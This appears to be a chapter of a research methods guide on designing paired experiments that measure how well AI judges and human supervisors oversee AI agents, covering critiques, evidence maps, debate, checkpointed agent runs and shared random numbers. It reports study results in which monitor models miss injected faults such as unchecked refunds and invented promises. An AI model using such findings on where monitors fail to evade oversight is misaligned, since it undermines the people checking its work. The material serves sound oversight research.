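Dwan and colleagues adapted the checklist from CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials, to crossover trials, in which each patient receives two treatments. They ask for the reasons for choosing a crossover, the number and length of the periods, any washout, and the number of people lost in each order and period. They recommend reporting results for each treatment in each period, and advise against testing for carryover. For yes-or-no outcomes, they ask for a table of matching and discordant pairs, like the one for the evidence map.

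*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) updated the main guideline, but the crossover version remains available. If whole teams of reviewers switch conditions together, *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (McKenzie, Taljaard and colleagues, 2025) is a closer match. Its checklist also includes the correlations between results from the same group, which other researchers need to plan a study.

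These checklists are designed for studies in which patients are the sample. An oversight study has a second sample, the runs, so it should also report how the researcher chose and divided them, and how many verdicts each received under each condition and in each position. The simplest way is to publish one row of data per verdict, giving the judge, run, condition, position, verdict and reference answer. Anyone could then fit a different model or repeat the permutation test. Of the 48 papers in Frattini and colleagues' review, only 12 had properly archived their data.

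## Does pairing work better when the judge is an AI model?

An AI judge removes the main obstacle to repeat reading, which is the judge's memory of the first reading. A language model does not change between uses, and each new conversation starts with only the text the researcher supplies. If a model judges run 17 with the raw log in one conversation and with the critique in another, the first reading cannot influence the second. The study therefore needs no washout, and the order of the conditions does not matter. With human judges, some influence can remain because, as Wang points out, people never completely forget their earlier thoughts.

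One model can therefore read all 40 runs under every condition. This gives the study the full precision of repeat reading, which human judges provide only if they forget each run before reading it again.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) took correct runs of a customer-support agent and made 300 faulty versions, each with one added fault. Four of the six kinds of fault, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge model that saw only the customer's request and the reply therefore received the same text for the faulty run and its original. With random sampling switched off, it gave the same verdict, confidence and explanation to both runs in all 151 such pairs.

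The model flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the fault, but it flagged the matching originals just as often, so it had not detected the faults. Without the originals, those rates would have looked like partial success. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of 100 correct ones.

### How contamination can return

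Asking for both verdicts in one conversation is the simplest way to lose this advantage. The design then becomes same-sitting reading, and the first verdict can shape the second. Judging ten runs in one prompt causes a similar problem, because the tenth verdict can depend on the first nine runs.

Some AI judges are agents that can write files and run code. A judge that tests the code may leave a new test in the project folder, where the next judge will find it. Memory features can also carry notes between conversations. The researcher should switch off memory features and start every review from a clean copy of the project.

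The researcher's memory can also bias the comparison. Someone who has studied the judge's mistakes on the 40 runs may rewrite the critique condition's instructions until they work well on those runs, while leaving the raw-log instructions alone. The critique would then have an advantage that might not extend to new runs. To avoid this, the researcher can tune the instructions on other runs and put the same effort into each condition. The instructions' wording can make a large difference. When Mohammadi's model saw every step but was instructed to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on the faulty runs and their originals was 69 percentage points instead of 100.

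The software that runs the model can also change during a study. With a reply-only prompt, Mohammadi's model flagged 34% to 76% of the faults on one version of the software, but 20% to 26% of the same faults on a newer version. A researcher who ran one condition before the update and the other after it could mistake the drop for an effect of oversight. Alternating the conditions throughout the study prevents this.

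Finally, AI verdicts can influence the reference answers. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic judges on 72 recorded cases from two data-analysis agents. After the judges flagged problems, the human reviewers changed nine labels from "pass" to "fail". The corrections seem justified, and leaving out those nine cases barely affected the results. But rechecking only the labels that an AI judge disputes can only move the reference answers towards its verdicts. It would be fairer to also recheck a random sample of the undisputed labels.

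### One reviewer, six conditions

*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, the source of the evidence-map counts analysed earlier, is a large paired study with an AI judge. Three coding agents each attempted the same 113 programming tasks, producing 339 implementations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol compared each implementation with a hidden reference solution and wrote 882 reference comments in total on problems in the agents' code. The same model then reviewed all the code through two review programs, Codex CLI and GitHub Copilot CLI, without access to those comments or solutions. Each combination of agent and review program is one configuration, so there are six.

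The reviewer always had the final code changes (the "diff") and the rest of the project, but what it received from the agent's log varied by condition. Recall is the share of reference comments that the reviewer found, averaged over the six configurations.

| What the reviewer received from the log | Recall | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (diff alone) | 23.03% | |
| The full log | 25.87% | 2.83 |
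| The full log, consulted after a first look at the code | 27.08% | 4.05 |
| The full log, with instructions to select useful evidence first | 27.83% | 4.80 |
| Only the messages, without tool calls or outputs | 29.03% | 6.00 |
| An evidence map made from the log | 30.35% | 7.32 |

The full log helped in only four of the six configurations. In the other two, both with code written by GPT-5.6 Sol, recall fell by 1.08 and 0.54 points. That code had only 185 reference comments, so the drops amount to two comments and one comment, which is weak evidence of harm. Reviewers with the full log retrieved only about 10% of its text, which may explain why the processed forms worked better.

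The evidence map helped reviewers find more of the reference problems with only slightly more comments. Across the six configurations, reviewers with the map made 1,994 comments and found 574 reference problems, while reviewers with the diff alone made 1,945 comments and found 428. (These counts include each reference problem twice, once for each review program.) The study did not measure how many of the other comments were wrong, so we don't know whether the map also caused more false alarms.

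A more serious problem is that the reviewers who saw only the diff did not receive the task description, while every form of the log included the user's original request. Some of the gain may therefore come from knowing what the code was supposed to do, and pairing cannot separate that from the benefit of the rest of the log. Adding a condition with the diff and the task description would separate the two. Comparisons among the five forms of the log don't have this problem.

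The researchers repeated one configuration, Copilot reviewing code by GPT-5.5, to see how much the results varied by chance.

| Recall | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff alone | 26.76% | 26.20% | 28.45% | 27.14% |
| Full log | 33.52% | 34.37% | 36.34% | 34.74% |
| Log after the code | 33.52% | 36.06% | 33.52% | 34.37% |
| Selected evidence | 34.08% | 34.08% | 34.08% | 34.08% |
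| Messages only | 37.46% | 36.34% | 36.34% | 36.71% |
| Evidence map | 38.31% | 36.06% | 35.77% | 36.71% |

Every form of the log beat the diff alone in every run, so chance variation in the reviews is unlikely to explain the gain in this configuration. However, the map no longer beat the messages, even though it cost two to four times as much per review to prepare and use. The repeats are less informative about the rest of the study because they cover the configuration in which the full log and the map had already shown their largest gains. They also use the same tasks, so their close agreement doesn't show how the results would vary with other tasks.

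### References from the same model

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the reference comments, reviewed the code, and decided which review comments matched the references. If the model tends to overlook a certain kind of bug, the references will omit that bug, and missing it will not lower any reviewer's score. This affects every condition, so it does not necessarily bias the comparison, but it does if one condition makes the reviewer's concerns more like the reference writer's without making the review better. The task description could have this effect, because the reference writer had it and the reviewers given only the diff did not.

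The researchers tested their method of writing references on 100 human-reviewed changes to public software. GPT-5.5 compared the first version of each change with the version the project eventually accepted, and recovered an average of 81% of the 126 human comments. But the accepted version was often a response to those comments, which made them easier to reconstruct. In the main study, the hidden solution was written independently of the agent's code, so a difference between the two might be a legitimate design choice. Also, every comment GPT-5.5 produced in all three rounds counted as a match for a human one, a surprisingly high match rate that may mean the matching was lenient.

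The 51 reference comments that explained why code failed its tests are better evidence, because the test results did not depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's opinion. Average recall on these comments was 40.40% with the map and 22.90% with the diff alone. However, the sample is small, and GPT-5.6 Sol still wrote the comments and matched them. People, or a model from another developer, could write references for a random sample of the tasks to check whether the gain stays about the same. *AgentLTL* (2026) takes a similar precaution by using a judge model different from all the agents it evaluates.

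### The same judge, a different verdict

A model with no memory can still give different verdicts on the same case, because it normally chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three recent models judged each agent run three times at temperature zero. Each model's three verdicts all agreed in 86.6% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model and the question. Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues collected five verdicts per case. On average, all five agreed 82% of the time for judges that read the full record and 92% for judges that mainly read the final text.

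Harder choices produce less stable verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small, older models to choose between two good answers 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the model's majority verdict on that question. The median was only 4% to 6%, so a minority of difficult questions caused most of the instability. The order of the answers also varied between trials, which may account for some of it.

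Stable verdicts can still be wrong. One system tested by Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues, which used simple text-matching rules, always repeated its verdicts but flagged all 72 cases, including the 39 that had no fault. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) notes that a judge that always prefers the first of two answers would also be perfectly consistent. *Transect* (2026) warns that different models can share the same errors, so agreement between them doesn't prove a verdict is correct either.

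Wang separates two sources of uncertainty in model comparisons. *Data noise* comes from which questions are in the test, and *prediction noise* comes from the different answers a model may give to the same question. Pairing cancels much of the data noise but not the prediction noise, which was usually larger in paired comparisons. The standard error from prediction noise was about twice that from data noise on a set of 500 mathematics problems, and about six times as large in a comparison of two closely related models on coding tasks.

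Wang studied models that answer questions, not models that judge agent runs, but the same calculation applies. Let *V*_run be the variance between runs in the true effect of the critique, and *V*_verdict the chance variance in one verdict with the critique minus one without it. If the judge gives *k* verdicts on each of *n* runs under each condition, the variance of the estimated gain is

(*V*_run + *V*_verdict/*k*)/*n*.

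Suppose an AI judge with the raw log is right 90% of the time on 20 easy runs and 50% of the time on 20 hard ones. The critique raises its accuracy to 90% on ten of the hard runs and doesn't change it on the other 30, so the average gain is 10 percentage points. *V*_run is then 0.03 and *V*_verdict is 0.30.

| Verdicts per run under each condition | Variance between runs | Variance from chance in verdicts | Standard error with 40 runs |
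|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 9.1 points |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 3.9 points |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3.2 points |
| No limit | 0.03 | 0 | 2.7 points |

With ten verdicts per run and condition, the study would have about a 73% chance of detecting the 10-point gain, which it would probably miss with only one. Reaching the same precision with one verdict per run and condition would take 220 runs, each with its own reference answer. Collecting more than ten verdicts would improve precision only slightly, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 40 runs.

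Averaging helps less if the critique's effect varies more between runs. Suppose it adds 40 points on all 20 hard runs but subtracts 40 points on ten of the easy ones. The average gain is still 10 points, but the standard error can't fall below 5.2 points, however many verdicts are averaged. Identifying the runs that the critique harms also takes many verdicts, since a fall from nine correct verdicts out of ten to five on a single run could easily be chance (p = 0.14 by Fisher's exact test).

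Majority voting and averaging give different results. If a judge is right 60% of the time on a run, many verdicts will average about 0.6, but their majority will almost always be correct. At 40%, the majority will almost always be wrong. Researchers should use majority votes if reviewers will use them in practice, and averages if reviewers will rely on a single verdict. Voting also can't correct a consistent mistake. In some of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent added one of four invented promises to its reply. The step-checking model always caught one of these promises, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. Taking the majority of three verdicts brought no measurable improvement overall.

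Setting the temperature low makes verdicts repeat more often but does not solve the problem. On one coding benchmark, Wang found that prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while total noise stayed about the same. At a low temperature, a judge that would otherwise be right half the time on a hard run may become consistently right or consistently wrong on it, so averaging repeated verdicts gains little. Fixing the random seed is not a reliable solution either.

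### Debate experiments with AI judges

Experiments on debate often reuse the same questions across several forms of oversight. An early large example is *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which compared debate with one-sided consultancy on 128 questions from each of nine tasks. The consultant argued each question twice, once for the right answer and once for the wrong one. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but debate's advantage over answering without help depended on the task and the judge.

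Kenton and colleagues also reused stored debates. To study what happens when a model chooses its own side, they found the debater in each stored debate whose assigned answer matched the model's own choice. But to test whether the order of the answers mattered, they generated new debates with the order reversed. The questions were still paired, but differences between the old and new arguments added noise.

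Elasky and colleagues paired their conditions more closely. A stronger model wrote one answer to each problem, and the answer stayed the same whether the model then defended it alone or a critic also assessed it. The researchers estimated uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of tasks, keeping all the verdicts on each task together.

Debate improved the judge's balanced accuracy by 14 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. The researchers then reused the stored arguments from one of the pairings where debate helped, and changed only the judge or its instructions.

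| Judge and instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller judge, original instructions | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Smaller judge, simpler instructions | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Larger judge, original instructions | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Larger judge, simpler instructions | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

The score with debate hardly changed. The gain shrank because the judge became better at assessing an answer without a critic. The last gain is not statistically significant. The original 14-point gain therefore came partly from instructions that made the smaller judge perform badly under consultancy. But simpler instructions lowered every score for a judge from another model family, and its share of readable verdicts in the debate condition fell from over 99% to 87%.

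This check would be very difficult with people, who would need to judge nearly a thousand problems again under each set of instructions. It also shows that thousands of verdicts from one AI judge can give a very precise estimate for that model under those instructions without showing how another judge would respond.

### What AI judges can predict about people

Some results should carry over to human judges. If a condition leaves out the information needed to detect a fault, no judge can find it reliably. For example, a person who saw only the reply could not distinguish Mohammadi's refunds without an eligibility check from correct runs either. AI judges can also help test a study's materials by exposing broken reference answers and runs too easy to be informative before anyone pays people to read long logs.

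The size of a gain is much less likely to carry over. With the same stored arguments, Elasky and colleagues found a gain of 14.0 points for one judge and 3.3 points for a larger model from the same family. The direction can also change. On questions where the judge had all the information the debaters had, Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped GPT-3.5 but made the weakest and strongest judges less accurate than when they answered alone. Kenton and colleagues used AI models as stand-ins for people, and list the lack of human judges as a limitation.

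AI judges also don't reproduce the practical difficulties of human oversight. The median AI code review took about two to seven minutes, depending on the condition. An AI judge in a fresh conversation can't show how much time a critique would save a person reviewing a 90-minute log, or what habits that person would carry into the next run.

Researchers can compare AI verdicts with human ones, as *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) does for agents that operate computers. But high agreement under one condition doesn't show that people and models benefit equally from another. If an AI judge agrees with people on 85% of 40 runs, they disagree on six, which is more than the four extra correct verdicts in a 10-point gain from a critique. A better test is to have people judge some of the same runs under both conditions, then compare their gain with the AI judge's gain on those runs.

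## What can be paired when oversight changes the episode itself?

When a supervisor can stop an agent, correct it or refuse to approve a step, the two conditions soon produce different episodes. In run 17, for example, a supervisor with only the raw log might let the agent make the faulty change at step 31, while one with a critique might object, and the agent would try something else. The measure also changes, from whether a verdict was right to whether the agent's final work is sound.

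The two runs can still have a lot in common.

| What both conditions share | What cancels | What still varies by chance |
|---|---|---|
| A saved run, copied at a chosen step | The task's difficulty and everything the agent did before that step | Whatever happens after that step |
| The task, the environment and the random numbers | The task's difficulty, and luck for as long as the two runs stay alike | Luck after the runs drift apart |
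| The task alone | The task's difficulty | All the luck in both runs |

Copying runs partway through can give a much more precise comparison than sharing only the task. Suppose a coding agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts at 20 easy tasks and 50% of its attempts at 20 hard ones, and supervision has no effect. Running each task once under each condition gives a standard error of 9.2 points, the same as for verdicts in the earlier example. Now suppose the researcher copies 40 saved runs at step 31, when 28 are on course and have a 95% chance of success, and the other 12 have gone wrong and have a 12% chance. Continuing one copy of each run under each condition gives a standard error of 5.7 points. Sharing only the task would take about 105 tasks to match that.

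### Copying a saved run

To copy a run, the researcher has to save both the agent's conversation and the state of the computer it was using. *SPROUT* (2026) describes a training system for coding agents that saves all the files after every turn. The system can start a fresh virtual machine from any of these saves, and each copy writes to its own storage, so one continuation can't affect another.

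Some checkpoints are incomplete. The one in *RippleCP* (2026) doesn't capture running programs, so a test server the agent had started would be missing from the copy. But the study sensibly runs the branches it compares in random order and applies the same stopping rule to both.

Even a copy that looks perfect may behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested 24 saved states in an environment where tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of the language model. The restored states matched the saved ones exactly, but their continuations differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20%. The checkpoint had omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed.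 Saving that position removed every difference.

Comparing copies of the same state would have missed this problem, because all five started from the same wrong position and so always agreed. Comparing final scores would also have missed it, because the script retried each failed call until it worked, so the scores never differed. Only a comparison with the original run, or with a state rebuilt by replaying its steps, exposed the error.

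The safest way to compare two oversight conditions is to restore the saved state for both, so that any flaw in the restoration affects both continuations. If the original recording serves as the unsupervised condition instead, a flaw in the restoration can be mistaken for an effect of supervision.

Copying also limits the study to what supervision adds from the copied step onwards. If a run is copied at step 31, the study leaves out anything a supervisor would have done earlier. Copies made later share more history but leave the supervisor less to change. If the supervisors are people, a different person should take each copy, as in split assignment.

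### Branch points chosen after a failure

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of its attempts at a task, with chance alone deciding which ones. A researcher takes the failed runs, restarts each from an early step with a hint added, and lets the agent continue. Even a useless hint will seem to rescue roughly 60% of the failures, because the researcher never reruns the successful runs, some of which would fail the second time.

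Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured this effect in simulated office work for an online shop, such as issuing refunds and handling product recalls. They gave 62 failed runs to AI models, which chose one step in each and replaced the agent's action there. The original agent then continued from that point five times. As a control, they replayed the agent's own action at the same step and let the agent continue another five times.

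When Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's own action at a random step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without this control, a correction that changed nothing would have received credit for all of those successes. The control also has to use the same step as the correction, because recovery rates differ between steps. The runs they selected recovered only 3.5% of the time on average when the agent restarted from its first irreversible action, far less often than at random steps.

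The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points over its control, with a standard error of about 6 points. Chance in the continuations can account for only about 3 of those 6 points, so adding runs would reduce the error more than adding continuations. The gain applies only to stubborn failures. The 62 runs came from nearly 800 first attempts, most of which succeeded, so the average gain over all attempts would be much smaller.

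Hindsight can also make a supervisor look better than it would be in practice. In a second test, AI supervisors watched the same 62 runs, mixed with 25 successful ones, without knowing how any ended. They could replace one action per run, just before an irreversible step. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points on the failed runs when it knew they had failed, but 30.6 when it watched them unfold. Three other models showed no clear difference. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to step in early and make the agent read something, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterward.

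The live test is a good model for paired studies of intervention. Every supervisor sees the same recording until it first intervenes, and a run without an intervention counts as zero effect, so the researcher needs to generate new continuations only where a supervisor acted. Including successful runs lets the researcher check whether a supervisor does harm. In this test, the supervisors intervened in between 1 and 8 of the 25 runs, with almost no effect on the outcome. The recording no longer applies after an intervention, so a supervisor that can intervene repeatedly would have to follow the new continuation.

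When Yan and colleagues tested whether their system could learn from corrections, they branched a run only if it failed its tests. They went back and told the agent to look for the root cause more carefully. If the new branch passed, the system used the pair as a lesson for later tasks. No branch continued without the hint, so some of those lessons may describe lucky second attempts. The final comparison used other tasks, so this luck did not directly inflate its scores.

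### An audit without a control

Zhao and colleagues scored the same runs before and after an intervention in a separate experiment from their comprehension study of AgentGUI. Small AI agents had to produce 15 files from a synthetic patient record. If any were missing, a larger model audited the work and the agent tried to fix the problems. There were 50 runs for each size of agent, measured in billions of parameters (B), and the published percentages imply these counts:

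| Agent | Complete before the audit | Complete after it | Audited runs that became complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 5 of 50 (10%) | 13 of 50 (26%) | 8 of 45 |
| 2B | 27 of 50 (54%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 8 of 23 |
| 4B | 22 of 50 (44%) | 39 of 50 (78%) | 17 of 28 |
| 9B | 46 of 50 (92%) | 49 of 50 (98%) | 3 of 4 |

Using the same runs removes differences in difficulty, but the researchers audited only incomplete runs, so the completion rate could only rise. No group of agents continued without an audit, the same gap as in a same-sitting study without a second-look control. If 28% of the incomplete 4B runs would have finished after a plain instruction to continue, the audit would have added about 18 percentage points instead of 34. That 28% is roughly the rate at random steps in Canale and Soulis's experiment, but the true figure could be quite different because their agents and tasks were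 different.

The audit may have helped, because the 4B agent often tried to save files in places where it had no permission and might not have noticed this by itself. But the scorer checked only whether the files existed, so a short script that listed the missing files might have worked just as well.

AgentGUI can save and restore an agent's conversation and files, so a better study would be fairly easy to run. The researcher could make three copies of each incomplete run, then give one copy the audit, one a list of missing files, and one an instruction to continue. The researcher could also audit some complete runs to see whether the audit ever spoils good work.

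### Sharing the random numbers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and a sampler picks one at random. One common sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Coupled token generation uses the same random numbers for two models, instead of the usual separate ones, so the models choose the same token if they assign the same probabilities.

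For example, suppose one model has a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly and another has a 70% chance. With separate random numbers, only the better model is right 28% of the time and only the worse one 18% of the time. With shared numbers, both are right 60% of the time, only the better one is right 10% of the time, and both are wrong 30% of the time, so the worse model is never the only one right. The average difference is 10 points either way, but sharing the numbers reduces the variance of the difference from 0.45 to 0.09, so the researcher needs only a fifth as many samples of that question.

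As with pairing by episode, the gain depends on the correlation between the two scores, so sharing random numbers helps when the same numbers tend to make both models right or both wrong. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) proved that this happens for questions with two possible answers, and for one-token answers from sufficiently similar models. In a test on computer science questions, two Llama models needed 120 samples with shared random numbers to reach the precision that took 200 with separate ones. The published version, *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2026), reports needing up to 75% fewer samples across several benchmarks. The comparisons between shared and separate random numbers use the same questions, so these reductions are in addition to the gain from pairing by question.

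The method suits oversight studies in one respect, because the same agent works under both conditions. Until the first intervention, its probabilities are identical, so shared random numbers produce identical text. The two runs branch exactly where the supervisor first acts, so no saved copy of the run is needed. After that, the agent responds to different text in each run. If one version is even one token longer, the shared random numbers also apply to different words, so the benefit probably fades quickly. Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the method on short answers, not on agent runs with dozens of steps.

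The researcher also needs control of the software that runs the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated four calls to a model hosted by another company, with the same input and the same random seed, and got a different answer every time. On their own system, all 34 repeated calls matched. Each task should have its own seed, shared by both conditions. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp used one seed for everything, their 24 states produced only four different original runs.

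### Why comparisons between outputs can change

Sharing random numbers doesn't change the expected difference in accuracy, but it can change the results when people or AI judges choose the better of two outputs. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two equally common questions. A model's win rate is the chance that its answer beats a rival's, averaged over its two rivals.

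| Model | Correct on question 1 | Correct on question 2 | Average accuracy | Win rate, separate numbers | Win rate, shared numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 70% | 15.45% | 5.25% |
| 2 | 48% | 90% | 69% | 15.68% | 2.25% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.23% | 3.00% |

Model 1 is the most accurate, but it has the lowest win rate with separate random numbers and the highest with shared ones. Collecting more comparisons would not remove this disagreement. Sharing turns many wins and losses that were due to chance into ties, which the win rate ignores, and it does so more for some pairs of models than others. In this example, subtracting each model's losses from its wins gives the same order as accuracy under both methods. This won't always hold when answers can be better or worse by degrees.

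The experiments used GPT-4o as the judge instead of people. With separate random numbers, a Llama model and a compressed version of it tied for first place, but with shared numbers the original ranked first alone. Both rankings are valid. Using separate numbers measures how often one model's output beats another's in ordinary use, where their random variation is independent, while sharing the numbers removes that independent variation from the comparison. An oversight study that asks people to choose between supervised and unsupervised work should therefore state which method it used and report the ties.

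### When only the task is the same

Two runs of the same agent on the same task soon have little in common, even if nobody intervenes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that repeated attempts often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, based on 60,000 runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model's score on the same task ranged from 0 to 0.679, although the researchers reset the software to an identical state before each run. Differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for 53.9% of the variance in scores in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026). Averaging several runs per task reduces the effect of this variation, but the agent has to complete every run in full and, in a study of human oversight, a person has to supervise each one.

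Live websites can add systematic differences between conditions. If all the unsupervised runs take place one week and all the supervised runs the next, a price change or a redesign can look like an effect of supervision. Alternating the conditions reduces this risk, and a private copy of the site removes it.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built sites to study manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes for sharing personal data. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, on eight others. The researchers balanced the order of the tasks and conditions. In the supervised condition, people watched a recording of Operator, which they could pause, or skip if they disagreed with Operator's actions. Everyone who supervised a given task therefore saw the same run, but nobody could redirect it.

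Avoidance rates were higher in supervised tasks for ten of the 16 designs, equal for four and lower for two. However, this comparison combines the effect of supervision with the effect of having Operator do the task. In an earlier phase without supervisors, Operator avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five.

| Designs | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
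|---|---|---|
| 11 that Operator had avoided by itself | 90% | 98% |
| 5 where Operator had stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |
| All 16 | 72% | 85% |

The supervisors may not have contributed to the gain on the 11 designs. On the other five, people's decisions mattered more, but skipping the recording could count as avoiding the manipulation even though the task remained unfinished. To measure what supervision adds, a study would need to compare Operator with and without a supervisor, and score completed tasks as well as avoided manipulations.

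Two conditions may share very little when the judge helps to create the episode. In an early debate experiment, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about stories they could not read. In the main comparison, the debaters and consultants were people, not AI models, and judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Judges questioned the debaters and consultants and decided when to stop, so each session produced its own transcript, and a debate and a consultancy shared at most the question about the story.

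The judges also weren't evenly matched between conditions. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, and each could judge only one question per story, to prevent leaks. Debates began in February 2023 but consultancies only in June, and by then some participants had changed and others had gained practice. The difference was still barely significant after the researchers adjusted for who was judging (p = 0.049), but that adjustment doesn't account for practice.

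Using the same questions in both conditions might not have made the result much more precise. Verdicts on the same question varied slightly more than verdicts overall, with variances of 0.15 against 0.13 for debate and 0.21 against 0.20 for consultancy. If some questions had been much harder than others, verdicts on the same question would have varied less than verdicts overall. The variance estimates are rough because most questions had only one or two sessions of each kind, and the researchers had deliberately chosen only hard questions.
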